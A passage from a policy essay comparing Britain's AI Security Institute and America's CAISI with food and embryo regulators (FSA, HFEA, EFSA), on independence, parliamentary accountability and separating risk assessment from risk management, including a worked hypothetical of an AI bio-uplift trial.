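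Parliament took six more years to act, and for a time it seemed likely to ban embryo research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and laboratories but had no legal power over them. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the 14-day limit, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991. The law required its chair and most of its members to come from outside medicine and embryo research.

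In 2002 the public learned that a Leeds clinic licensed by the HFEA had fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm. An official review called for changes at both the clinic and the HFEA, but Parliament kept the HFEA and in 2015 gave it the job of licensing a new technique that uses a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The HFEA's earlier standing probably helped it survive, but so did the legal requirement for clinics to be licensed, which meant that some body had to issue licences. Its record is better evidence that politicians trusted it than that the wider public did.

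### The GM Nation debate

Twelve years after the HFEA opened, the government held a national debate to try to address public concern about GM crops. The debate, called GM Nation, ran for about six weeks in June and July 2003 under an independent steering board. It included more than 600 public meetings and drew nearly 37,000 completed questionnaires. Most people who took part were hostile to GM crops, and more than half of those who filled in the questionnaire wanted them never to be grown in Britain.

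The organisers knew that people with strong opinions were more likely to come to the meetings, so they also ran discussion groups with people who had not volunteered. These participants started out less certain and became more worried as they learned more, though they also saw some possible benefits for medicine and poorer countries. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues surveyed a representative sample that summer and found that the public was doubtful but much less decided than the people at the meetings, so both sides could claim that the country agreed with them.

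In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Its manufacturer withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and no company has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since. Opponents of GM crops got what they wanted, but not because the debate had changed anyone's mind or produced an institution people trusted to decide.

The GM Nation debate came much later in the controversy over GM crops than the Warnock committee did in the one over IVF. By 2003, campaigners had been destroying trial crops for years, supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own products, and BSE had led people to doubt official assurances about food. The government published its study of the costs and benefits of GM crops only a week before the debate ended, its review of the science a few days after it ended, and the main results of its field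 trials about three months later. Infertile couples obviously benefited from IVF, whereas many shoppers thought GM food benefited only the companies that sold it.

The two exercises also had different purposes. Warnock's committee had to recommend rules, and its report gave Parliament a specific limit to vote on and an authority to create. GM Nation collected opinions, which ministers promised only to take into account. Neither exercise settled opinion, so it is a little unfair to criticise GM Nation for that. People who believed that an embryo had the moral status of a child still believed it in 1991. But they had lost a vote in Parliament and could hold scientists to a clear limit, and a public authority could stop any laboratory that broke it.

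AISI most closely resembles the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which also had expert staff, started work before a disaster and depended on the cooperation of those it examined. The Authority had the advantage of being a stopgap, since Warnock had already proposed a statutory body. The scientists it dealt with also wanted regulation, because Powell's bill had shown them that the alternative might be a ban. AI developers in Britain have not faced a comparable threat, so they have less reason to support a regulator that could stop their work. AI is also already widely used, as GM ingredients were by the late 1990s, and people are forming opinions about it without waiting for an official inquiry.

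## Independence from ministers

Parliament gave the HFEA its powers, and only Parliament could take them away. AISI has no such protection, because ministers created it, renamed it and moved it to another department without needing a vote, and they could close it in the same way. If AISI one day finds a serious danger in a model from a company that ministers hope will invest in Britain, people will want to know whether it is free to tell them about it.

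### What outsiders can check

Formal independence is freedom from outside direction in law, and actual independence is that freedom in practice. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared regulators in western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs shows that a law can protect an advisory body without protecting its chair. Parliament created the council in 1971, and ministers must consult it before they change a drug's legal classification. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed its chair, the pharmacologist David Nutt, who had argued in public that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD.

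Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a body has a basis in law, who can appoint and dismiss its leaders, who sets its budget, who decides what it works on, and whether it can publish without permission. Freedom to publish is probably the most important of these for an institute whose main product is information. In October 2019 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Boris Johnson, then prime minister, its finished report on Russian interference in British politics, which it could not publish until he cleared it. He cleared it only after the general election that December, and voters did not see it until July 2020.

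Actual independence is harder to observe. A body that never contradicts ministers may be obedient, or it may agree with them. Disagreements are more informative, because outsiders can see whether the body made its view public and whether its leaders kept their jobs.

### How Parliament designed the Food Standards Agency

Early in 1997 Tony Blair, then leader of the opposition, asked Philip James to design a new food agency. James was a nutrition scientist who ran the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen. He delivered his report the day before the general election, and the new Labour government published it a week later. James blamed the loss of public confidence on MAFF's conflict of interest, poor coordination between the many bodies responsible for food safety, and uneven enforcement of food law. The government set out its own version of his plan in a white paper, *The Food Standards Agency: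 A Force for Change*, in January 1998. Parliament passed the Food Standards Act in November 1999, and the FSA began work in April 2000.

Most of the act's main provisions correspond to something that had gone wrong over BSE. The FSA's main objective is to protect public health from risks connected with food, and to protect consumers' other interests in food. It has no duty to promote farming or the food industry, though it must consider the costs and benefits of its actions, including farmers' losses.

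The FSA is a non-ministerial department, which means it is a government department led by a board instead of a minister. Health ministers answer for it in Parliament. Under the old system, the health department learned of BSE late, and the public heard about the risk mainly from agriculture ministers. The new agency could itself speak about food safety, through people who did not also have to defend the government's farming policy.

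Ministers appoint the FSA's board, but they have to consider whether a candidate has financial or other interests that could prejudice the work. The act also lets them remove a member only on limited grounds, such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness for the role. Nutt had no comparable protection. "Unfitness" is open to some interpretation, but a minister who used it to remove a chair for giving unwelcome advice would have to defend that reading in public and perhaps in court.

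Section 19 of the act lets the FSA publish its advice, including advice to ministers, and most of the information it holds. It must weigh any need for confidentiality against the public interest, and it cannot publish what another law forbids, but it does not need a minister's consent. In 1989 the government published Southwood's report in full, but publication alone was not enough, because ministers dropped the caveat, which was half of the scientists' conclusion, from their statements. Southwood's panel had finished its work by then, and no one had the ongoing job of telling the public about such omissions. Section 19 gave the FSA the legal power to do so.

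Parliament also gave the FSA powers to gather its own information, which made it less dependent on a ministry's choice of research. The agency took over the Meat Hygiene Service, whose inspectors worked in slaughterhouses, and gained the power to monitor how well local councils enforced food law. SEAC had learned that advice about spinal cord was of little use if nobody checked whether slaughterhouses removed it.

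The funding provisions were weaker. The government first proposed to pay for part of the agency's work with a flat charge of £90 a year on shops, restaurants and other food businesses, but dropped the idea after the businesses objected. The FSA has relied mainly on money voted by Parliament, along with charges to slaughterhouses for inspection. A levy would have made it less dependent on the Treasury, though more exposed to complaints from the businesses that paid. A government that disliked the FSA's advice could cut its budget without amending the act.

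### What the law did not protect

From the start, the FSA's remit was narrower than its title suggested, because the government left the licensing of pesticides and veterinary medicines with MAFF. The agency then ran into trouble over subjects it was free to discuss. In 2000 its first chair, the zoologist Sir John Krebs, said on television that people who bought organic food for extra nutrition or safety were not getting value for money, because there was no evidence that it offered either. This was a defensible summary of the science, but many people bought organic food for the sake of wildlife or farm animals, and to them the new consumer watchdog seemed to have taken a side.

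Genetically modified food caused a similar dispute. The FSA opposed European plans to label ingredients made from GM crops even if no test could detect the modification, arguing that nobody could enforce such a rule. Consumer groups replied that shoppers wanted to know how their food had been produced. In 2005 Brenda Dean, a Labour peer, reviewed the agency's first five years. She credited it with real progress but reported that many of the people she consulted thought it was biased against organic food and in favour of GM food, and that it had departed from its usual reliance on evidence when it spoke about them.

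Blair's government favoured GM crops, so when the FSA agreed, critics could suspect it of following ministers. The FSA could answer that it had reached its own conclusion, but the agreement proved neither claim. A disagreement over beef gave better evidence of its independence. In July 2003 the FSA's board advised ministers that testing could safely replace the rule that had kept cattle over 30 months old out of food since 1996. Ministers did not announce that they would accept this advice until December 2004. Because the board had published its advice, the public could see that ministers had not yet acted on it, which had rarely been possible under MAFF.

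In July 2010 a new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the FSA to the Department of Health, and most labelling policy unrelated to safety to Defra, which had replaced MAFF. The FSA had spent years promoting "traffic light" labels that showed at a glance whether a product was high in fat, sugar or salt, and large food companies had fought them. Some campaigners saw the change as the industry's reward. The government said it wanted to bring public health policy together in one place, which was also a reasonable aim. The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more.

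Ministers made the change without asking Parliament to rewrite the agency's objective. Section 19 still protected what the FSA could say, but the FSA no longer had staff or responsibility for some of the subjects on which it had annoyed people. After inspectors found horse meat in beef products in 2013, the National Audit Office reported that the division of responsibilities had caused confusion. Selling horse as beef is primarily fraud rather than a danger to health, so the FSA and Defra both had a part in dealing with it.

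Pettifer's account of the FSA's falling ratings in 2023 suggests that statutory independence did not separate the agency from the government in the public's mind either. People cannot take the agency's separate board and powers into account if they do not know about them. Independence still affects what the agency tells them, even if it does little to improve their opinion of the agency.

### AISI inside the government

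The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate, an ordinary administrative unit, of a government department. The Labour government once intended to change this. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises the government's reply to a parliamentary committee, which said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

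A law could give AISI power over companies without making it independent of ministers, or the reverse. If it gave AISI a right to demand models from developers but left it as a directorate, ministers would have as much control over it as before. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed making AISI an independent technical body.

AISI's staff are civil servants, with the usual employment protections and a duty of political impartiality. Its leaders have no special protection against removal for unwelcome findings, and some have also advised the government directly. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and as vice-chair she is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office.

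Leung's earlier double role has received too little attention. In the Cabinet Office's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised her both for building AISI and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She was therefore in charge of testing the industry's products while also helping the government expand the industry. Nothing suggests that this affected a test result. But James had identified the same combination of duties as a main reason the public lost confidence in MAFF, and Parliament designed the FSA to avoid it.

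Ministers also control AISI's remit. When Kyle renamed AISI, he told the Commons that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Under Burnham, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The prime minister announced these as his own decisions, though they may be excellent uses of AISI's time.

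The same statement shows that AISI's warning to Burnham became public because he asked the institute to publish its letter on the day he quoted it to MPs. The letter openly described the limits of current safety techniques, and he deserves credit for having it published. But it also supported his argument for an international agreement, so the episode does not show what would happen to a letter that embarrassed him. AISI regularly publishes research under its own name, but it has no statutory right to do so against a minister's wishes, and the civil service code bars officials from disclosing official information without authority. If a minister stopped a publication, no rule would require anyone to disclose it.

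### CAISI and the White House

A government can quickly change the leadership of a testing body that has no legal protection, as events in the United States showed in 2026. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that he was out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reported that the Commerce Department gave no public reason and expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The department put Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, in temporary charge, and he was still the acting head in November.

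Between those departures, the president changed who would assess the most capable models. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. He gave the job to the Treasury, the agency responsible for civilian cyber-defence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The other agencies have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, the unit within NIST that already tested such models.

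A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but in November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

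The White House then took a more direct part in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that in the spring Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

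The Associated Press still described CAISI as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Any independence it had depended on its superiors leaving it alone, and they had stopped doing so. The same story mentioned critics who worried that the administration might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. None of the reports showed that anyone had changed a test result. But when CAISI says it has found no serious danger in a model, readers now have less reason to rely on that finding, because they cannot know whether CAISI would have been allowed to report a danger.

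The table applies the five checks to the FSA and the two AI bodies.

| Check | FSA | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament with a stated objective | None of its own; a directorate of a department | A unit of NIST, set up by the executive branch |
| Appointment and dismissal | Ministers appoint the board, but the act limits grounds for removal | Government appoints leaders, who have only ordinary employment protection | Two directors left in 2026, one reportedly forced out after four days |
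| Budget | Mostly from Parliament, with some inspection charges | From the government; about eight times CAISI's | $10 million a year |
| Control of the agenda | Board decides within the remit; ministers removed nutrition and some labelling in 2010 | Ministers set the remit and assign tasks | White House officials help manage it; other agencies lead on cyber assessments |
| Publication | Legal power to publish without ministers' consent | Publishes often, with no legal right to do so | Reports stopped after a reported instruction in June 2026 |

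Formally, AISI and CAISI are very similar. AISI has had more money, steadier leadership and more freedom to publish because successive British governments have wanted it to have them. A prime minister who disagreed could put it in CAISI's position within months, without a new law.

### The case for staying close

Many people who know this field think AISI is useful because it is inside the government. They have a good case, and the BSE crisis supports part of it. Southwood's panel came from outside MAFF, but being outside left it poorly informed and did not make it bold. It had no specialist in prion diseases, relied heavily on the ministry for information, and guessed at what ministers would accept.

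An AI evaluator needs information that only the state holds even more. Judging whether a chatbot's instructions for a biological weapon would work requires knowing what does work, and governments rightly keep that secret. On hacking, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, know which weaknesses hostile states are exploiting, and they will not share this with an outside body that might publish it. AISI took its interim director from GCHQ and can work with the intelligence agencies because it is also part of government. A more independent institute might be free to publish but, without the agencies' information, limited to the less important part of the problem.

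Setting up an institute without legislation is also faster. Nearly three years passed between James's report and the FSA's first day, whereas Britain's AI taskforce became an institute in about seven months. AISI has since had to test new models that sometimes arrive only weeks apart. If the government had waited for an act of Parliament in 2023, AISI might have missed several generations of models and the chance to find their weaknesses before release.

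Being in government also helps with recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into the civil service despite paying less than private companies. People who take a large pay cut presumably want something in return, and AISI can offer them access to secret information and a chance to influence national policy. A small statutory agency far from Downing Street would have less to offer.

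The best evidence of that influence comes from late November 2026. In their letter of 29 November, AISI's directors warned that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. By the following evening Burnham had quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs, called for an international agreement and announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He had already spoken to the heads of two AI companies that weekend. Few independent regulators have moved a prime minister so quickly. The Associated Press reported a similar argument for the American changes, that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

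These are strong reasons to give an institute access to the government's information and leaders, but much weaker reasons to let ministers control what it publishes or dismiss its director at will. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) already combines such access with legal protection. It produces the official economic forecasts, works closely with the Treasury and sees tax plans before the chancellor announces them. Yet the law gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Chancellors have often disliked its forecasts but still had to present their budgets alongside them.

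The comparison is limited because a budget's secrets expire when the chancellor delivers it, whereas a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous. A law for AISI would need a permanent exception for such material, and ministers would be tempted to apply it too broadly. Parliament could reduce the temptation by requiring ministers who withhold a finding to tell the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret documents. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked for a similar balance in a June 2026 letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. He called the NSA's expertise critical but asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

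Legal independence would still have drawbacks. Ministers may speak less frankly to an adviser who can publish, and might seek advice elsewhere. The OBR publishes its forecasts, but the Treasury keeps its own economists to advise the chancellor in private. If AISI became more like the OBR, the government would probably want a smaller private team as well, and the two would compete for the same few experts. Findings the public can rely on seem to justify these drawbacks, though less clearly in a country with fewer specialists than Britain.

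### Answering to Parliament

A body that ministers cannot direct has to answer to someone else, or it may become complacent or pursue its own ideas about what the public should fear. The FSA reports annually to Parliament, and ministers kept a reserve power to direct it if it seriously failed in its duties. AISI's accountability is simpler in theory, because it answers to a minister who answers to Parliament, but MPs may therefore hear about its work mainly from the people who control it.

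The Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When AISI replied, it proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. He sent a copy to the AI minister and asked for an answer by 15 September.

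AISI gave evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies, and last from a panel of AISI and senior government officials. The committee's report in November called AISI's work "invaluable", so the quarrel seems to have done no lasting harm.

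One late meeting is weak evidence of contempt for Parliament. That summer AISI had to brief a new prime minister, move to a different department and respond to the Hugging Face breach. The reorganisation may also have made it unclear which MPs should supervise AISI. Byrne's committee examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office. Narayan is a minister in both departments. Chi Onwurah's committee was asking questions about the same breach, and she addressed them to Narayan, not to AISI.

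The more lasting problem is that AISI's witnesses cannot speak independently of ministers. Under long-standing guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. De Zoete can explain how his testers work, but if an MP asked whether the government had ignored a warning from AISI, he would have to defend the government's position or leave the question to a minister. The FSA's chair does not have to speak for a minister and can tell a committee what the board advised.

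Defenders of the present arrangement could reply that elected ministers should speak for the government, and that officials who argue with them in public undermine democratic control. The committee itself said that decisions about which risks to accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. This objection is strong against an unelected body that can ban a product, but much weaker against one that reports what a model did in a test, because MPs can hold ministers responsible for a decision only if they know what ministers were told.

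Members of Congress have had the same difficulty with CAISI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing an undisclosed security concern, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) reports that in August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for judging such risks, and what part CAISI played. Even the vice-chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, who was one of the five, could not tell from the outside who had assessed the models.

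## Separating the assessment of risk from decisions about it

The senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026 knew who had restricted Anthropic's models, but not who had assessed them. Risk assessment is the scientific judgement of how likely and severe a harm is, and risk management is deciding which risks to accept and what to do about the rest. A toxicologist might estimate that a food additive will cause cancer in one person in a million. Whether shops should sell it also depends on what the additive is good for and what people would eat instead, and toxicologists have no special authority on those questions.

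Throughout the BSE crisis, officials and scientists confused assessing risk with deciding what to do about it, and the European Union responded by giving the two tasks to different organisations. AISI seems to fit that model, since it tests and advises and leaves the decisions to others. But it is much less clear who makes those decisions for AI than for food.

### The American report of 1983

American regulators faced a similar problem before BSE. By the early 1980s, critics were challenging federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Some companies suspected agencies of exaggerating cancer risks to justify rules they already wanted, and an industry group proposed having a central scientific panel assess the risks instead. Congress ordered a study, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*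 (1983). Its 14-member committee included a trade union safety expert, a chemical company employee and Paul Slovic, who later proposed the asymmetry principle.

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, which the National Research Council's *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* restates. Hazard identification determines whether a substance can cause a given harm. Dose-response assessment estimates how the harm varies with the dose, and exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people receive. Risk characterisation combines these results into an estimate of the expected harm. Regulators weigh that estimate against costs, benefits and what is practical only after the assessment is complete.

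The US Environmental Protection Agency had already recommended in the 1970s that its staff analyse health data on pesticides separately from the economic effects of regulating them, according to EPA's history of its work on risk. But the 1983 report gave agencies a shared vocabulary. Warner North, a member of the committee, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the description of the two tasks was perhaps the most widely reproduced part of the 1983 report.

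The committee wanted agencies to distinguish between assessing risk and deciding what to do about it in their thinking and their documents, but to keep both tasks in the same organisation. It feared that scientists who were separated from regulators would answer the wrong questions or answer too late. In a covering letter to the report, the council's chairman, Frank Press, wrote that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not remedy.

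### Why the European Union created a separate assessor

There are two arguments for separate organisations. First, scientists who also make policy, or whose department will have to pay for it, have a reason to adjust their findings to suit it. Second, politicians who can attribute a decision to scientists do not have to defend it themselves. David Byrne, the European commissioner for health and consumer protection, made both points when he presented his plans for a food authority. "You must separate assessment from management, scientists from politicians," he told The Irish Times in *EU hopes safety body will clean up food industry*, contrasting his plan with the American FDA, which handles both assessment and management.

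Byrne's plan appeared in the European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000). The Commission had already reorganised its scientific committees in 1997, after BSE. They had since produced some 256 opinions but could not keep up with demand, and they had to delay other work when dioxin contaminated Belgian animal feed in 1999. So the Commission needed more scientific capacity as well as more independence.

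The white paper gave three reasons for not letting the new authority manage risks. Giving regulatory powers to an independent body could weaken democratic accountability. The Commission also needed to keep control of inspections to make sure countries acted on the results. And the EU's treaties did not allow such a transfer of power. The first reason would apply to any government, but the other two concern the EU's own structure. The Commission also had an interest in the outcome, since the plan left its powers intact.

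According to *European Food Authority* (2000), a report in the *British Food Journal*, the British government, which had just opened the FSA, supported a European authority but was concerned that the plan did not fully address the need to integrate risk assessment, management and communication. London and Brussels had drawn opposite conclusions from the same crisis, though they agreed that a ministry responsible for farmers' incomes should not be in charge of food safety.

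### How EFSA works

*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (European Parliament and Council, 2002), which created EFSA, defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of a harmful effect on health, and risk assessment as a scientific process with four steps that closely follow the American ones. It describes risk management as a distinct process of weighing policy options, in which officials may consider legitimate factors besides the science. The white paper's examples of such factors included animal welfare, the environment and consumers' expectations of product quality.

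Panels of outside experts produce EFSA's scientific opinions, with support from its staff. There were originally eight panels, each covering a field such as contaminants, animal health or genetically modified organisms. A scientific committee coordinates them. The Commission, the European Parliament and member states can all ask for an opinion. EFSA can also start work on its own initiative, so it can look into a hazard even if the Commission would prefer not to know about it. This matters because MAFF had been able to choose which questions its advisers considered.

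EFSA cannot ban or approve anything. For most products that need approval, it publishes an opinion, the Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it in a standing committee (described in Laaninen 2017). National authorities do most of the inspecting and enforcing. They also have their own scientists, who sometimes disagree with EFSA's. When that happens, the regulation requires the two bodies to resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it.

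The system worked largely as intended for bisphenol A, a chemical used in the linings of food cans. In 2023 EFSA cut the amount it considered safe to consume every day by a factor of 20,000. Germany's federal risk assessment institute proposed a limit a thousand times higher than EFSA's, and the two bodies published an account of their differences. The Commission then had to choose a policy, and in December 2024 it banned the chemical from most materials that touch food. Anyone who objected could see what each group of scientists had concluded and who had made the decision.

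Genetically modified crops show how separation can fail. Member states have repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject crops that EFSA's panel found as safe as conventional ones. The decision then returns to the Commission, which has usually approved the crop and cited EFSA's opinion. National ministers can tell voters that they did not support it, and the commissioners can say that they followed the science and the rules. The arrangement was supposed to make elected politicians answer for the risks they accept, but here they have found a way to avoid it. Ansell and Vogel wrote in 2005 that the reforms after BSE had tended to intensify disputes about the relationship between assessment and management rather than settle them.

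### Both tasks in one agency

The FSA both assesses risks and makes decisions about them. Expert committees advise it on the science, and its board decides what to recommend to ministers or, in some areas, what the agency will do. When it advised in 2003 that testing could replace the ban on older cattle, it judged both how large the remaining risk was and whether people should accept it.

BSE is also an argument for this arrangement, because an agency that both inspects slaughterhouses and assesses risks is more likely to notice a false assumption like SEAC's about spinal cord. But its scientists may start to defend a policy because their colleagues made it. The FSA reduces this danger by keeping its expert committees separate from its board and publishing their advice, which is close to what the American committee recommended in 1983.

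Separation alone also does not keep scientists honest. Southwood's panel adjusted its advice to suit MAFF. The public also shows little sign of preferring one arrangement. Europeans trust EU institutions and national authorities about equally, although national authorities are organised in many different ways.

### Value judgements inside the assessment

A deeper objection is that scientists cannot finish an assessment without making value judgements, so no boundary can cleanly separate facts from policy. Erik Millstone, one of the main critics of MAFF's use of science, has argued this for decades. *European Policy on Food Safety*, by Millstone, Lang and colleagues, summarises their response to the Commission's white paper, written for the European Parliament. Millstone argues that every assessment starts from assumptions about which harms matter, what to compare them with and how much evidence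 is enough, and that science alone cannot supply these.

The result of a risk assessment can depend on what assessors compare the risk with. In the 1990s, British officials assessing a GM crop tended to compare its effects on wildlife with those of conventional farming, which already used a lot of weedkiller. Austrian officials preferred to compare them with those of organic farming. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same crop was harmful without either getting a fact wrong.

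The scientists who disagreed about bisphenol A faced a similar choice. EFSA's panel relied on studies in which the chemical increased one type of immune cell in mice, and it treated the increase as a sign of possible harm. The German scientists were not persuaded that such a change would make people ill. More research might settle that question, but until then each body had to decide how cautious to be, and those decisions account for much of the difference between their limits.

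The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a general version of the argument in 1953. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People reasonably demand better evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision about what to do to whoever has to act.

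Jeffrey's reply is good advice for an institute tempted to declare a model "safe", but it does not remove every value judgement, because scientists must decide what to measure before they can assign probabilities. Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, found that scientists and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins as they go along. She thought that advisers who insisted on a strict boundary could hide these negotiations rather than avoid them.

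The 1983 committee had conceded much of this. It listed dozens of points where someone assessing a possible carcinogen has to choose between scientifically defensible options, such as counting or ignoring benign tumours in rats. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write guidelines for them in advance. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards, later adopted a similar rule that decision-makers should set risk assessment policy before an assessment begins, after consulting the scientists and other interested people.

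This is the best answer to the objection. The value judgements remain, but elected politicians or their officials make the important ones openly, before they know which answer would suit them. Congress did something like this in 1958, when it banned food additives that caused cancer in animals or people, however small the dose. In 1977 Canadian scientists found that saccharin caused tumours in rats, and the FDA proposed a ban. Diabetics and dieters protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. The original rule was probably too crude, but voters knew their representatives had made it and could demand a change.

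Setting assumptions in advance has limits. Assessors run into choices that nobody foresaw, especially with a new technology, and ministers could choose assumptions that guarantee the answer they want. But outsiders can at least criticise a published assumption, which they couldn't do with Southwood's decision to leave out a politically difficult ban, because nobody outside the panel knew about it.

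### From 10% to 18%

A hypothetical test of an AI model shows where these choices arise. Suppose an institute recruits 1,000 people with no training in biology and gives them a laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a pathogen. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use a new AI model. The success rate is 10% without the model and 18% with it.

The increase is 8 percentage points, and statisticians can calculate how far chance might have affected it:

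margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.043

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. If the institute ran the test properly, it has good evidence that the model helps novices with this task. Ministers, developers and campaigners should all be able to accept that finding, whatever they think about AI.

But the result is only part of a risk assessment. In the terms of the 1983 report, the institute has identified a hazard and learned something about how much the model increases it, but it has not estimated exposure. That would require knowing how many people would try to make the pathogen and how often those who completed this step would complete the others:

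extra attacks per year = serious attempts per year × increase in success × chance of completing the other steps

With 20 serious attempts a year and a 5% chance of completing the other steps, the model would add 0.08 attacks a year, or about one every 12 years. With two attempts a year, it would add one every 125 years. Intelligence agencies might be able to estimate the number of attempts, but an AI laboratory can't.

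Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine what to do. One attack every 125 years with a model's help may be intolerable if it could kill a million people, but the same model may help thousands of researchers develop medicines. Someone has to weigh the risk against the benefits, and testing AI models does not qualify a person to do that on everyone else's behalf.

The burden of proof can also decide the outcome. Suppose the government had allowed a model to raise novices' success by at most 5 points. The true increase could plausibly be 4 points or 12, so at the usual standard of evidence the institute cannot prove that the model exceeds the limit, and the developer cannot prove that it doesn't. The developer can therefore release the model if the institute has to prove danger, but has to wait if it must prove safety itself. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would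 take longer, and evaluators sometimes have only days. With 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about −2 to 18 points, so the burden of proof would decide the outcome for a wider range of limits.

The choice of comparison matters as much here as it did for GM crops. If people can already download a model that raises novices' success to 16%, the new one adds only 2 points. That comparison seems fair for a developer whose rivals have already released similar models. But if every developer compares its model with the latest one available, five successive releases could each add 4 points and stay within the limit, while together raising novices' success from 10% to 30%.

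Some of a tester's choices affect the measurement itself. The AI Security Institute has reported that models do better on its tests when they can use more computing power. A tester who sets a low cap on computing power is in effect assuming that an attacker could not afford more. The institute's staff may be well placed to make that assumption, but a minister who relies on the result needs to know that they made it.

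According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023. This is useful evidence of how quickly AI is improving, but it does not settle at what level a developer should add safeguards or when ministers should worry.

### Who sets the limits for AI

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) followed with a statement in October 2026. It wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. AISI described its role as contributing expertise to an "industry-wide effort", and hoped to help establish best practice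 that could later inform formal technical standards.

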